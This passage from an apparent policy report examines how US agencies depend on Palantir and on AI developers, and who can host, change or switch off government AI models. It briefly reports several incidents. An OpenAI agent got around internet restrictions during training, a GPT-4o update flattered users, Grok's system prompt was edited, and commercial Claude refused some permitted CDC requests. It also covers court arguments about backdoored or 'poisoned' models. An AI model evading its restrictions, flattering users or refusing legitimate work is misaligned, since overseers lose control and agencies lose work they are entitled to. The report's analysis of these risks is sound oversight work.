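The five ceilings in the table add up to about $12.7 billion, which greatly overstates what agencies have bought. By about May 2026, they had obligated (legally committed) $414.1 million under the Army agreement, or 4% of its ceiling, according to the contract database Federal Compass. HigherGov (2026) shows $104.9 million for Homeland Security at the end of May. Its records from September 2025 show $328.9 million for Maven and $11.5 million for Veterans Affairs. These four amounts total about $860 million, or 7% of their combined ceilings, though the two older figures have probably grown.

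Public records can also understate the total. Barchart puts Palantir's US government revenue for 2025 at $1.855 billion. The only total for federal obligations over a similar period is $1.02 billion for the 2025 fiscal year. It comes from Ithildin's *Palantir Technologies*, an anonymous dossier that deserves little weight. If that figure is roughly right, different accounting periods, classified work, and work that Palantir does under other companies' contracts might each explain some of the gap.

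The competition labels need care too. The Homeland Security entry is labelled "Full and Open Competition", but it also lists a single offer, with the reason "Only One Source". The agreement probably sits under a Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue contract open to any qualifying company, and takes its label from there. An auditor should therefore check the number of offers. Veterans Affairs received four, so Palantir faced rivals there. The IRS interface has the same label as the other two, but that doesn't establish that anyone else bid.

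### One agreement in place of 75

The Army's agreement replaced 15 contracts that Palantir held directly and 60 related ones. The U.S. Army (2025) expects volume discounts, faster purchasing and an end to reseller fees. *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (Breaking Defense, 2025) quotes an Army official as saying that the service could now buy software "a la carte". The Army also uses this approach with other vendors. Its chief information officer called the deal "one of many" in *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (Nextgov, 2025), and a later Army enterprise contract has a ceiling of $20 billion.

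When the Army had 75 separate contracts with Palantir, a dispute over one did not interrupt the others. Now a disagreement about the shared terms could affect every order. But the Army also has more buying power because it negotiates as one large customer, and one team can see everything it buys from Palantir, which dozens of separate contracting officers could not.

The U.S. Army justified an award without competition by writing in its notice of intent that only Palantir can directly provide "the full suite of their commercial solutions". That is true of any company and its own products. The Army had already chosen Palantir when it defined its need as Palantir's software. A better argument in the notice is that Palantir has security authorisations for every relevant "impact level", the Pentagon's grade for how sensitive the data on a cloud service may be. A rival would need time to get the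 same authorisations.

The notice also promises a reassessment every 18 to 24 months, so the first should fall between January and July 2027. It adds that the agreement "will NOT substitute competition on ANY future programs". An auditor can begin to test that commitment against the orders placed so far. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024) reported that Vantage, the Army's data platform for readiness, logistics, recruiting and finance, already ran on Palantir's software under a contract of up to four years. A year later the Army bought Vantage through the enterprise agreement, for one year and $68.9 million, according to HigherGov (2025). That order keeps the commitment because it moved existing work into the agreement. A sole-source order to modernise the screens of the Army's logistics system, also in HigherGov, may not, depending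 on whether Palantir already did that work and whether the Army counts it as a new program.

### Why the next agency pays less

The first agency to adopt a platform must do work that later ones can partly avoid, such as getting security approval, connecting the platform to existing systems and spending months negotiating a contract. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, took evaluation licences for its financial operations under the Army agreement, and HigherGov records that all the Army's terms apply to the order. The agency could therefore try the software without negotiating its own contract. The Navy placed a $56 million order under the same agreement in February 2026, according to Voidly (2026), which copies federal spending data.

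Separate agencies can each make a sensible choice and still leave the government as a whole worse off. In a hypothetical case, Palantir charges an agency $10 million a year, and a rival would charge $8 million a year but first needs $15 million for security approval and integration. Over five years, Palantir would cost the agency $50 million and the rival $55 million, so the agency chooses Palantir. Four more agencies make the same calculation and the same choice. If all five had chosen the rival and split its start-up cost, each would have paid $43 million. In practice they could share only part of that cost, because each agency has its own systems to connect. Noticing even a partial saving requires looking across agencies, which is not the job of any single contracting officer.

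The same thing can happen inside one agency. During a pilot at the IRS, Palantir did some "incidental ontology mapping", linking data to common objects as on the NHS platform. In April 2025 the IRS gave the company another $1.5 million, without competition, to finish the mapping, according to OrangeSlices AI's *IRS extends Palantir contract to finalize Data Ontology Mapping of IRS Infrastructure*. That September the IRS ordered the data interface, which the contract record describes as a "semantic layer" that standardises data across the agency. Any other bidder would probably have had to redo some of the mapping or learn Palantir's.

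The contract for the interface is the cheapest in the table, but the interface may become one of the most important control points because it is meant to give any app the IRS chooses access to IRS data. If the agency's future software uses it to reach tax records, replacing Palantir will mean reconnecting all of that software. The IRS has good reason to modernise, since its criminal investigators keep case files in folders on individual agents' computers and in locked cabinets, according to documents published in 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS*.

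### How Claude reached defence users

A prime contractor can also gain control over other companies' products, because it decides which ones to connect to its platform. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since November 2024 "through a partnership with Palantir Technologies", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

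Before an AI developer's model can be used on a classified network, it needs security approval, and someone has to connect it to the systems there. Palantir already had software on those networks, including its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which Maven uses to access language models. Commercial AIP customers choose from a catalogue of models, but far fewer are available on classified networks. CSIS reports that Claude has powered Maven's language features to date.

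In this arrangement, the prime contractor stands between the developer and the user. The later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon's "platform partners" agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means to enforce the policy, so it had to rely on the partners and the Pentagon to comply. Intermediaries can also be involved in repairs. When the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the government and "third-party partners" to fix the problem.

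Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", meaning one AI developer. Palantir answers that its software works with many models. That reduces the customer's dependence on any one developer, but not on Palantir. The Pentagon turned against Claude in 2026 in a dispute over Anthropic's usage policy, but it kept Maven. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June Palantir launched a product for running Nvidia's open models, whose weights anyone can download. An agency could then hold its own copy of a model and still need Palantir's software to use it.

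The government can overrule Palantir's choice of models. Its lawyer told the court that the supply chain risk designation barred Anthropic from covered systems as a subcontractor as well as a prime contractor, so Palantir couldn't have kept Claude in those systems while the designation stood. The court later found the designation unlawful. AI companies can also make agreements with the government directly. The Pentagon signed one with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply classified networks. CSIS says it is unclear which of their models, if any, will reach Maven through AIP. An assessor should find out whether the agency can require its prime contractor to connect a particular model, how long that would take and who would pay.

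### Does this amount to control?

The evidence for dependence is strongest at the Pentagon. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS cites. People still approve the decisions, but a command that has trained only 20 people for this work couldn't quickly find the roughly 2,000 more it would need if the software stopped.

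In an August 2026 memo with the subject line "Funding Palantir", Feinberg told officials to fund up to $243.9 million of the company's services by the end of March 2027 and to look for more money through 2028. Wakeman (2026) noted in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that the memo did not mention the justifications required for buying without competition. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* that the permitted grounds include urgency and the lack of another source. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026), a Pentagon official called such memos "standard practice" across many suppliers, but declined to name another company that had received one through the same programme. The memo is good evidence that Palantir has support at the top of the department,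 but not that it has leverage, because nothing in the memo suggests that Palantir threatened to withhold anything.

Some agencies have resisted the company. Palantir filed a protest in 2026 because the Defense Intelligence Agency would not consider a commercial product for its new data system, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026), a docket entry from the congressional watchdog that hears such protests, lists a Palantir protest against the agency as dismissed. The entry gives no reasons, and GAO can dismiss a protest because of a procedural fault or because the agency changed its mind, so the dismissal doesn't establish that the agency was right. But a company that controlled defence purchasing would probably not need to file a protest to be considered. Outside the federal government, New York City's public hospitals cancelled a Palantir contract after public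 protests, as The Intercept reported.

The Pentagon therefore depends heavily on Palantir for Maven, and the IRS may come to depend on it heavily for its data. There is no publicly known case of Palantir extracting a concession from a US agency by threatening to withdraw, and such a threat would put a very large share of its business at risk. Palantir would probably use its leverage less openly, for example by charging a higher price at renewal or responding slowly to a request to connect a competitor's product.

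### What Palantir's reply covers

Palantir has long told critics that its customers own their data and that it processes it only on their instructions. On Maven, the company says its software makes no lethal decisions and humans remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

The reply about data answers the common fear that the company might sell tax records or merge two departments' files for its own purposes. The NHS contract contains terms to prevent this, and the Army's notice promises consistent data rights for the Army. But a promise to follow instructions protects citizens only from the vendor, not from a government that gives harmful instructions. This is why much of the argument about Palantir's immigration work is about government policy.

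Owning the data also gives an agency little say over how the software treats it. In the IRS's common layer, for example, someone must decide whether a sole trader and the company she owns appear as one taxpayer or two, and every app that uses the layer follows that decision. The IRS can direct this choice only if someone on its staff knows the question came up. Palantir decides which features to add, change or retire and which outside models to support, so a small agency may find that the product develops to suit the Army instead.

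Support staff are another gap. Contract documents that The Intercept obtained describe Palantir's engineers working closely with IRS personnel to continuously update the investigators' tools. If the contract ended, the IRS would keep its records but lose those engineers. An assessor can test how much the IRS depends on them as in the NHS, by checking who made the latest repairs and changes. Comparing the results across agencies would also show whether several rely on the same few Palantir engineers.

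## Checking who hosts the model and who can switch it off

An AI model used by officials may run on the developer's own servers, in a large cloud company's data centre, or on a classified network that the developer cannot reach. The chat window looks much the same in each case, but different companies can stop the service, so an assessor should first find out where the model runs.

### The government versions in late 2026

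FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services, grades them Low, Moderate or High. The Pentagon adds its own impact levels, including level 5 for sensitive unclassified data and level 6 for secret data.

| Offering | Where the model runs | Security grade |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise for government | OpenAI's own government service | FedRAMP Moderate |
| ChatGPT Gov | Microsoft's Azure cloud, through the agency's own account | That of the agency's Azure environment |
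| OpenAI's models and its coding tool, Codex | Amazon's government cloud | FedRAMP High, level 5 |
| Claude for Government | An accredited environment for Anthropic's own application | FedRAMP High |
| Claude for other software to call | Amazon's and Google's government clouds | FedRAMP High, up to level 6 |
| Claude Gov | Partners' platforms on classified networks | Classified |
| Gemini for Government | Google's cloud | FedRAMP High |
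| Grok for Government | xAI's own service, in the basic offer | Depends on the version bought |

The grades for OpenAI's products come from OpenAI, and those for Claude come mostly from Anthropic's *Claude for government*. They apply to the hosting, not the model. Anthropic's *Public sector FAQs* explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and a model is only a component that runs inside one. An agency that loses its host therefore can't move the same model to just any other computer and keep the accreditation. A high grade also doesn't show who could suspend the account.

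OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* says an agency installs ChatGPT Gov in its own Azure account, on top of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The agency runs the chat application, but Microsoft runs the model and the agency never receives the weights, so OpenAI's term "self-hosting" is only partly accurate. OpenAI's usage policies still apply.

The newer ChatGPT Enterprise service needs no such installation. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had reached the Moderate grade in April. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers one day after their public release in July. Later that month, the Department of Health and Human Services opened several of them to all its staff. Because OpenAI runs the service itself, it can deliver new models this quickly and could withdraw one just as quickly.

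According to Anthropic, Claude for Government also follows the company's commercial releases. An agency should ask who hosts its copy. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it would offer Claude to federal employees through FedStart, Palantir's service for running other companies' software in accredited environments. RTTNews' *Palantir's FedStart to bring Anthropic's Claude AI to U.S. government* reported that Google Cloud would host it. Anyone using that version depends on Anthropic, Palantir and Google, plus any reseller.

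Claude Gov is a separate set of models for national security work. Anthropic limits access to people in classified environments, according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*. The models' future at the Pentagon is doubtful. A California court found one designation of Anthropic unlawful, but the Pentagon had also excluded the company under a second statute. A federal appeals court upheld that exclusion in September 2026, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude, though civilian agencies may still use it.

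Google develops Gemini and owns the cloud it runs on, so it holds two control points, the model and its hosting, for which Anthropic's customers usually depend on different companies. xAI, now part of SpaceX, sold agencies a basic version of Grok with an option to upgrade to one that met federal security requirements.

### From a dollar a year to metered use

The first federal deals cost almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranged for each agency to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year (GSA, 2025). Anthropic matched the price and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency for a deal through 2026, and xAI charged 42 cents for one running to March 2027.

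A GSA official later said agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long-term purchase. That is a sensible reason for a trial, but at this price staff can also build habits and workflows around a product before anyone has to justify its cost. Palantir's free system for housing Ukrainian refugees had a similar effect in Britain.

OpenAI's $1 deal expired on 30 September 2026, as MeriTalk reported. Its replacement runs to the end of 2028 and covers state, local and tribal governments too. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the usage charge. GSA says there is no minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency can leave without owing anything.

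A hypothetical agency has 10,000 staff, each using $20 worth of the service a month at list price. Under the first deal, the agency paid $1 for the year. Under the second, it pays $10 per person per month, or $1.2 million a year. If the discount and the waiver both lapse in 2029, the same use will cost $2.4 million a year, plus $1.8 million a year in licence fees. The agency could refuse, but by then its staff would have relied on the product for more than three years.

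A metered service can also stop if the agency reaches a spending limit it has set. Someone should check whether the software then warns an administrator or just refuses requests, especially near the end of the financial year.

### Who could stop each version

The best evidence on who can switch a model off comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who had negotiated with the company, told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

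The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot view the prompts. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Much of this evidence came from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector, which would normally call for caution, but the government did not rebut it despite having strong reason to.

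That finding applies only to Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The other arrangements give the developer more power, as the next table shows. The entries on withdrawal are inferences from how each arrangement works, and an agency's contract may require more notice.

| Arrangement | Who can stop it | Who can see prompts | If the developer withdraws | If the host or intermediary withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
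| Developer's own service, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Government or basic Grok | The developer, at once, and any company hosting it | The developer and host, within their contracts | The service ends | The service stops until the developer finds another host |
| The agency's own cloud account, as with ChatGPT Gov | Microsoft or the agency | The agency, and Microsoft within its contract | Microsoft may have to remove the model, depending on its agreement with OpenAI | The service ends |
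| A cloud company's government region, as with Claude on Amazon | The cloud company or the agency | The agency, and the cloud company within its contract | Depends on the developer's agreement with the cloud company | The agency must move to another cloud that offers the model |
| Developer and host in one, as with Gemini on Google's cloud | Google | The agency, and Google within its contract | The service ends | The same, since Google is also the host |
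| A partner's platform on a classified network, as with Claude Gov | The partner, the cloud company or the agency | The agency and its contractors | The installed model keeps working but gets no new versions | Staff can't reach the model, although it still works |

In the column on prompts, "within its contract" means that the contract limits what the vendor may do with prompts. OpenAI, for example, promises not to train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers type or receive, but its servers still have to process the prompts.

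If a reseller leaves, the agency can often buy from someone else. OpenAI's new deal, for example, lets agencies order directly or through resellers and cloud marketplaces. A shared government platform is harder to replace at short notice. In February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on the same day GSA suspended all of the company's models on USAi, the platform GSA runs to give agencies access to AI. Agencies that relied on USAi lost access to Claude, even though Anthropic was still willing to supply it.

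### Vendors that stopped a service by choice

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft found evidence for parts of the report, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft continued to provide other services to the Israeli military.

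Microsoft said it had reached this view from its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's content. Bills and support requests reveal a good deal about what a customer is doing, so a vendor may be able to enforce its terms even if it can't read a government's data. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August article. The warning may have given it enough time to avoid much of the harm, but few benefits offices could move their records that fast.

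In September 2026, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models after one of its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) got around internet restrictions during a training run, the Press Trust of India reported. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it act through other software, for example by searching a database or filling in a form. Without tool use, an agency could still have a model draft letters, but could not have it open case files and enter decisions.

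It is not known whether any government user lost service. The press took the announcement to be about training, and OpenAI's phrase "most capable models" could refer only to unreleased systems. But ten days before the incident that led to the pause, OpenAI had promised governments access to GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model. An agency planning to use Astra for executed functions would have needed to ask whether "inference" included its own use of the model.

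### Orders from the vendor's own government

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the company received an export control order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The order barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

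Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, three days after launching Fable 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a complete shutdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, explains that blocking people by nationality was impractical because customers shared the same cloud service. An account usually shows who pays, and a company with an American address may employ people from many countries.

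The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safety restrictions. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor flaws that were already known. It disagreed with the order but complied at once and called the matter a misunderstanding.

The shut-off affected people and software differently. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian news report, says that new chat sessions moved to another Claude model, while sessions already open on Fable 5 ended in an error. Requests from other software to Fable 5 failed. An official drafting a memo could therefore carry on with a slightly different assistant, but a claims system that called Fable 5 by name would have stopped until an engineer changed it.

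Some government users were probably affected, because Anthropic disabled the models for all customers and had reserved Mythos 5 for vetted research partners and government cyber defenders. Claude for Government, which follows the commercial releases, may have lost Fable 5 as well. It isn't publicly known which agencies had started using either model, or whether any public service suffered. The harm was probably small, because agencies had only three days to become dependent on the models. The same order a year after launch would have been much harder for them to handle.

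In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft accepts that Khan lost access to its services but says it never suspended them for the court as a whole. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft or the court's staff closed the account. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

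### The added exposure of a foreign customer

A government that buys from a foreign vendor can't change the vendor's home law, as it could with a domestic vendor, and its contract gives it limited help. In the Dutch case, a judge could order Broadcom to keep supporting the tunnels agency because no American law forbade the support. If Washington had banned it, Broadcom would have had to choose between a Dutch penalty and an American prosecution.

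Storing data in the buyer's own country solves less of this problem than many buyers expect. The NHS contract's limits on access from abroad protect patients' privacy, but they would not stop a US order to suspend Foundry, because the order would go to Palantir rather than the data centre. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, also lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, wherever it is stored.

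A deliberate cut-off of an allied government seems unlikely. American cloud companies earn a great deal abroad, and one such order would drive customers away from all of them. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would fight in court any order to suspend their services. But British users lost Fable 5 as a side effect of a US rule about foreigners in general, on a Friday evening, before a court could have heard any objection.

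Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. Chips help only if the government also has a model to run on them. A state that holds a copy of an open model's weights, and employs people who can run it, could keep working after a foreign order, though the model may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

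### Checks an agency can run

Most of this work needs no special access, and an auditor can ask for it in a few weeks.

1. Trace the route. Ask the supplier to name every company between the official's keyboard and the model, including resellers, and to state in writing which of them can disable an account.
2. Send a test prompt with an unusual phrase in it, then ask each company on the route for every log that contains the phrase. A company that finds it can see prompts, whatever its brochure claims.
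3. For each company, write down which country's government could order it to stop, and whether it has promised to give notice or go to court first.
4. Look for model names written into the agency's own software. Each one is a place where the Fable 5 shut-off would have caused an error.
5. Choose a substitute model now, and check that its host already has the security grade the agency's data needs.

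The sixth check is a planned shut-off drill. An agency can run one without the vendor's help by blocking the connection at its own firewall, as the Department of Homeland Security did to Anthropic's tools in March 2026. The drill should start with one team for half a day, exclude cases where a delay could hurt someone, and give a named official the power to reconnect. Observers record how long staff take to notice, which other systems fail unexpectedly, and how many cases staff can finish by hand.

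The last number shows how long the agency could cope. If $a$ cases arrive each day and staff can finish $m$ of them by hand, the backlog after $d$ days is

$$B = d\,(a - m).$$

When the service returns, it can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity, $s$ cases a day, so the delay lasts another $B/s$ days. In the invented benefits office, suppose 1,000 claims and changes arrive each day and the 30 remaining staff can decide 8 each, or 240 a day. A five-day stoppage leaves 3,800 cases waiting. If the software can normally handle 200 more cases a day than arrive, it needs another 19 working days to catch up, so a one-week stoppage means late rent for some households for about five weeks.

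An agency that hasn't run a drill has to learn all this during the real event. On 2 March 2026, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" to Claude.

The drill should also test the substitute, and should cut off the host as well as the developer. An office that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude inside Amazon's government cloud is protected if OpenAI withdraws, but it would lose both models if Amazon suspended its account.

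## Testing what the vendor can change in the model

A vendor can also affect a state function by changing how the model behaves while the service keeps running. Staff notice a shut-off within minutes but may take months to notice that a model has begun to read handwritten payslips differently. An assessor therefore has to find out who can change the model's behaviour and whether the agency would detect a change before it affected people's cases.

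### Four ways to change what a model does

When a developer retrains a model's weights, it replaces the whole model with a new version. Retraining can alter any part of the model's behaviour, including parts the developer meant to leave alone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

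Most AI products add a block of text, called a system prompt, before whatever the user types. Anyone who can edit that text can change the model's behaviour from the next request onwards, without retraining it. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt. In a benefits office, one added sentence telling the model to distrust payslips without a tax reference could send thousands of claims to the fraud queue overnight.

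Filters are programs separate from the model that can check each prompt or answer and block it. The company that runs them can tighten them without changing the model. An official whose request is blocked sees only a refusal, and usually can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter.

When a developer or host stops offering an old version of a model, the agency has to send its claims to another model. Some software requests "the latest version" instead of a specific one, in which case the switch happens without any action by the agency's engineers.

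The next table shows who controls each of these under the main hosting arrangements. The entries are inferences from how the arrangements work, and a contract can assign control differently.

| Arrangement | New weights | Instructions | Filters | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service, such as ChatGPT Enterprise | The developer | The developer, with additions by the agency | The developer | The developer |
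| A cloud company's service, such as ChatGPT Gov or Claude on Amazon | The developer trains them, and the agency can often choose among the versions on offer | The agency or its contractor | The cloud company, sometimes with settings for the agency | The cloud company, usually on the developer's timetable |
| A partner's platform on a classified network, as with Claude Gov | The developer trains them, and the partner and the Pentagon decide whether to install them | The partner or the agency | The partner or the agency | The partner or the agency |
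| An open model on the agency's own computers | The agency decides whether to install them | The agency | The agency | The agency |

A contract that freezes "the model version" may cover only the weights. The vendor could then change the answers an agency gets by editing the model's instructions or tightening a filter, even if the agency is still using the same model it tested.

### The requests that Claude refused at the CDC

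The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran into such restrictions in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in that version: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these protections.

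A disease agency presumably asks about pathogens in ways that would look alarming from a member of the public. It isn't publicly known whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a separate safeguard, such as a filter. A company can relax a filter quickly, but fixing a refusal that comes from training may require a different model. In an email to the Pentagon sent no earlier than 4 December 2025, Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved", so the repair was still incomplete then. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

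The CDC case is good evidence that restrictions designed for the general public can obstruct government work even when the vendor and agency have no dispute. An agency should also test the exact product it will use, because the CDC would have learned little about the commercial Claude from tests of Claude Gov, despite the shared name.

### What Anthropic could change at the Pentagon

The fullest public evidence on a developer's technical access comes from the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to accept an "any lawful use" clause. Under Secretary Emil Michael made the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memorandum, writing that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of hidden biases or backdoors, and of "drift", in which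 the model gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that he also cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights".

The claim about interference during an operation, which Michael soon dropped, had the least support. The California court found nothing in the government's record that explained, even in outline, how Anthropic would access a deployed model. The company's role ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor.

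Drift, as Michael described it, would also require Anthropic to deliver a new model. A deployed Claude model is static, so it can't degrade by itself, and Anthropic can't patch a few lines of it, so any change requires replacing the whole model. Its results can still get worse if the work changes, for example when employers adopt a new payslip format that the model handles badly, but Anthropic doesn't cause that.

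Before a new version of the model goes into operational use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate it independently. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with human responses and with those of earlier models or other baselines. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work and only responds to feedback and requests.

Most of these findings rest on the same unrebutted declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government relied on the declaration's account of the testing in its argument, which makes that account more credible than an ordinary vendor's assurance. But the judge was deciding on written evidence, and she cited no independent engineer's inspection of the systems. Her order describes who tests the models and by what method, but not how many cases they use or which faults they have caught.

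Michael's concern about hidden biases held up better than his other claims, though it isn't specific to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. By the summer, its lawyers were arguing that the danger was a future version that Anthropic had "poisoned", and that access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The court answered that the Pentagon had never explained why its own tests would miss such a problem.

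### Why the two courts could both be right

In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a parallel exclusion under a broader law while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, which contain built-in safeguards against uses the company considers harmful. The judges told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery.

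The majority based its September ruling on how Anthropic can change Claude before delivery. Anthropic had said that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the judges' concern that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", which might cause a critical defence system to "fail to engage". The majority also cited tasks that Claude had already refused for government users.

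The two courts were describing different moments. Suppose the Pentagon installs one version of Claude in January and its successor in September. Between those dates, Anthropic cannot change what the installed model does, as the California court found. The September version, however, reflects every choice the company made in training it, including any new refusals. A developer in this position can change the model's behaviour only when the customer installs a new version, and its leverage depends largely on how long the customer can postpone doing so.

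Law firms have criticised the September ruling for giving this too much weight. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and "could in theory push updates". "Push" describes ordinary cloud software better than Claude Gov, because the Pentagon and its hosts test and approve each version first. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article from a technology industry association, says the majority read the statute's word "manipulate" to mean no more than "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". By that definition, every developer manipulates a model by training it. National Law Review draws the same conclusion about any application developer that can push software updates. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court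 to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

The amber argument is strong for some functions and weak for others. A military analyst needs a model that can cope with new weapons and new adversaries, and an old version would fall behind its rivals within months. The benefits office needs a model that can find the income on a payslip. Its regulations change often, but they are in the rules engine, which the office can revise without changing the model. The office could probably keep one version for years if the host continued to offer it, though people trying to cheat the system would also have years to learn the model's weaknesses.

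An agency that does need new versions depends on its tests, which brings back the question that the Pentagon left unanswered in California.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a fault occurs in a proportion $p$ of cases, independently from one case to the next. The chance that $n$ test cases all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

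At 1,000 claims and changes a day, the benefits office handles about 250,000 in a working year.

| Fault occurs once in | Cases it affects in a year | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 or 3 | 300,000 |

By the same formula, if the office tests 1,000 cases and finds no fault, it can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which still allows for 750 wrong cases a year. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000.

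Someone also has to recognise the fault, which means knowing the right answer for every test case. Checking 30,000 cases by hand at ten minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three caseworkers. Using old claims with known outcomes saves much of this labour, but those outcomes include the old office's mistakes.

An agency can find faults with fewer tests by choosing cases deliberately instead of at random. Suppose one claimant in 100 has several employers, and the model misreads one in 100 of their claims. The fault then occurs once in 10,000 claims overall, so the agency would need to test 30,000 random claims to be likely to catch it. If it tests only claimants with several employers, 300 are enough. This works only if someone thinks to test that group, and retired caseworkers may be the best people to ask.

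The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent. Thirty thousand payslips from one large employer share a layout, so they amount to far fewer than 30,000 separate tests of how the model reads payslips.

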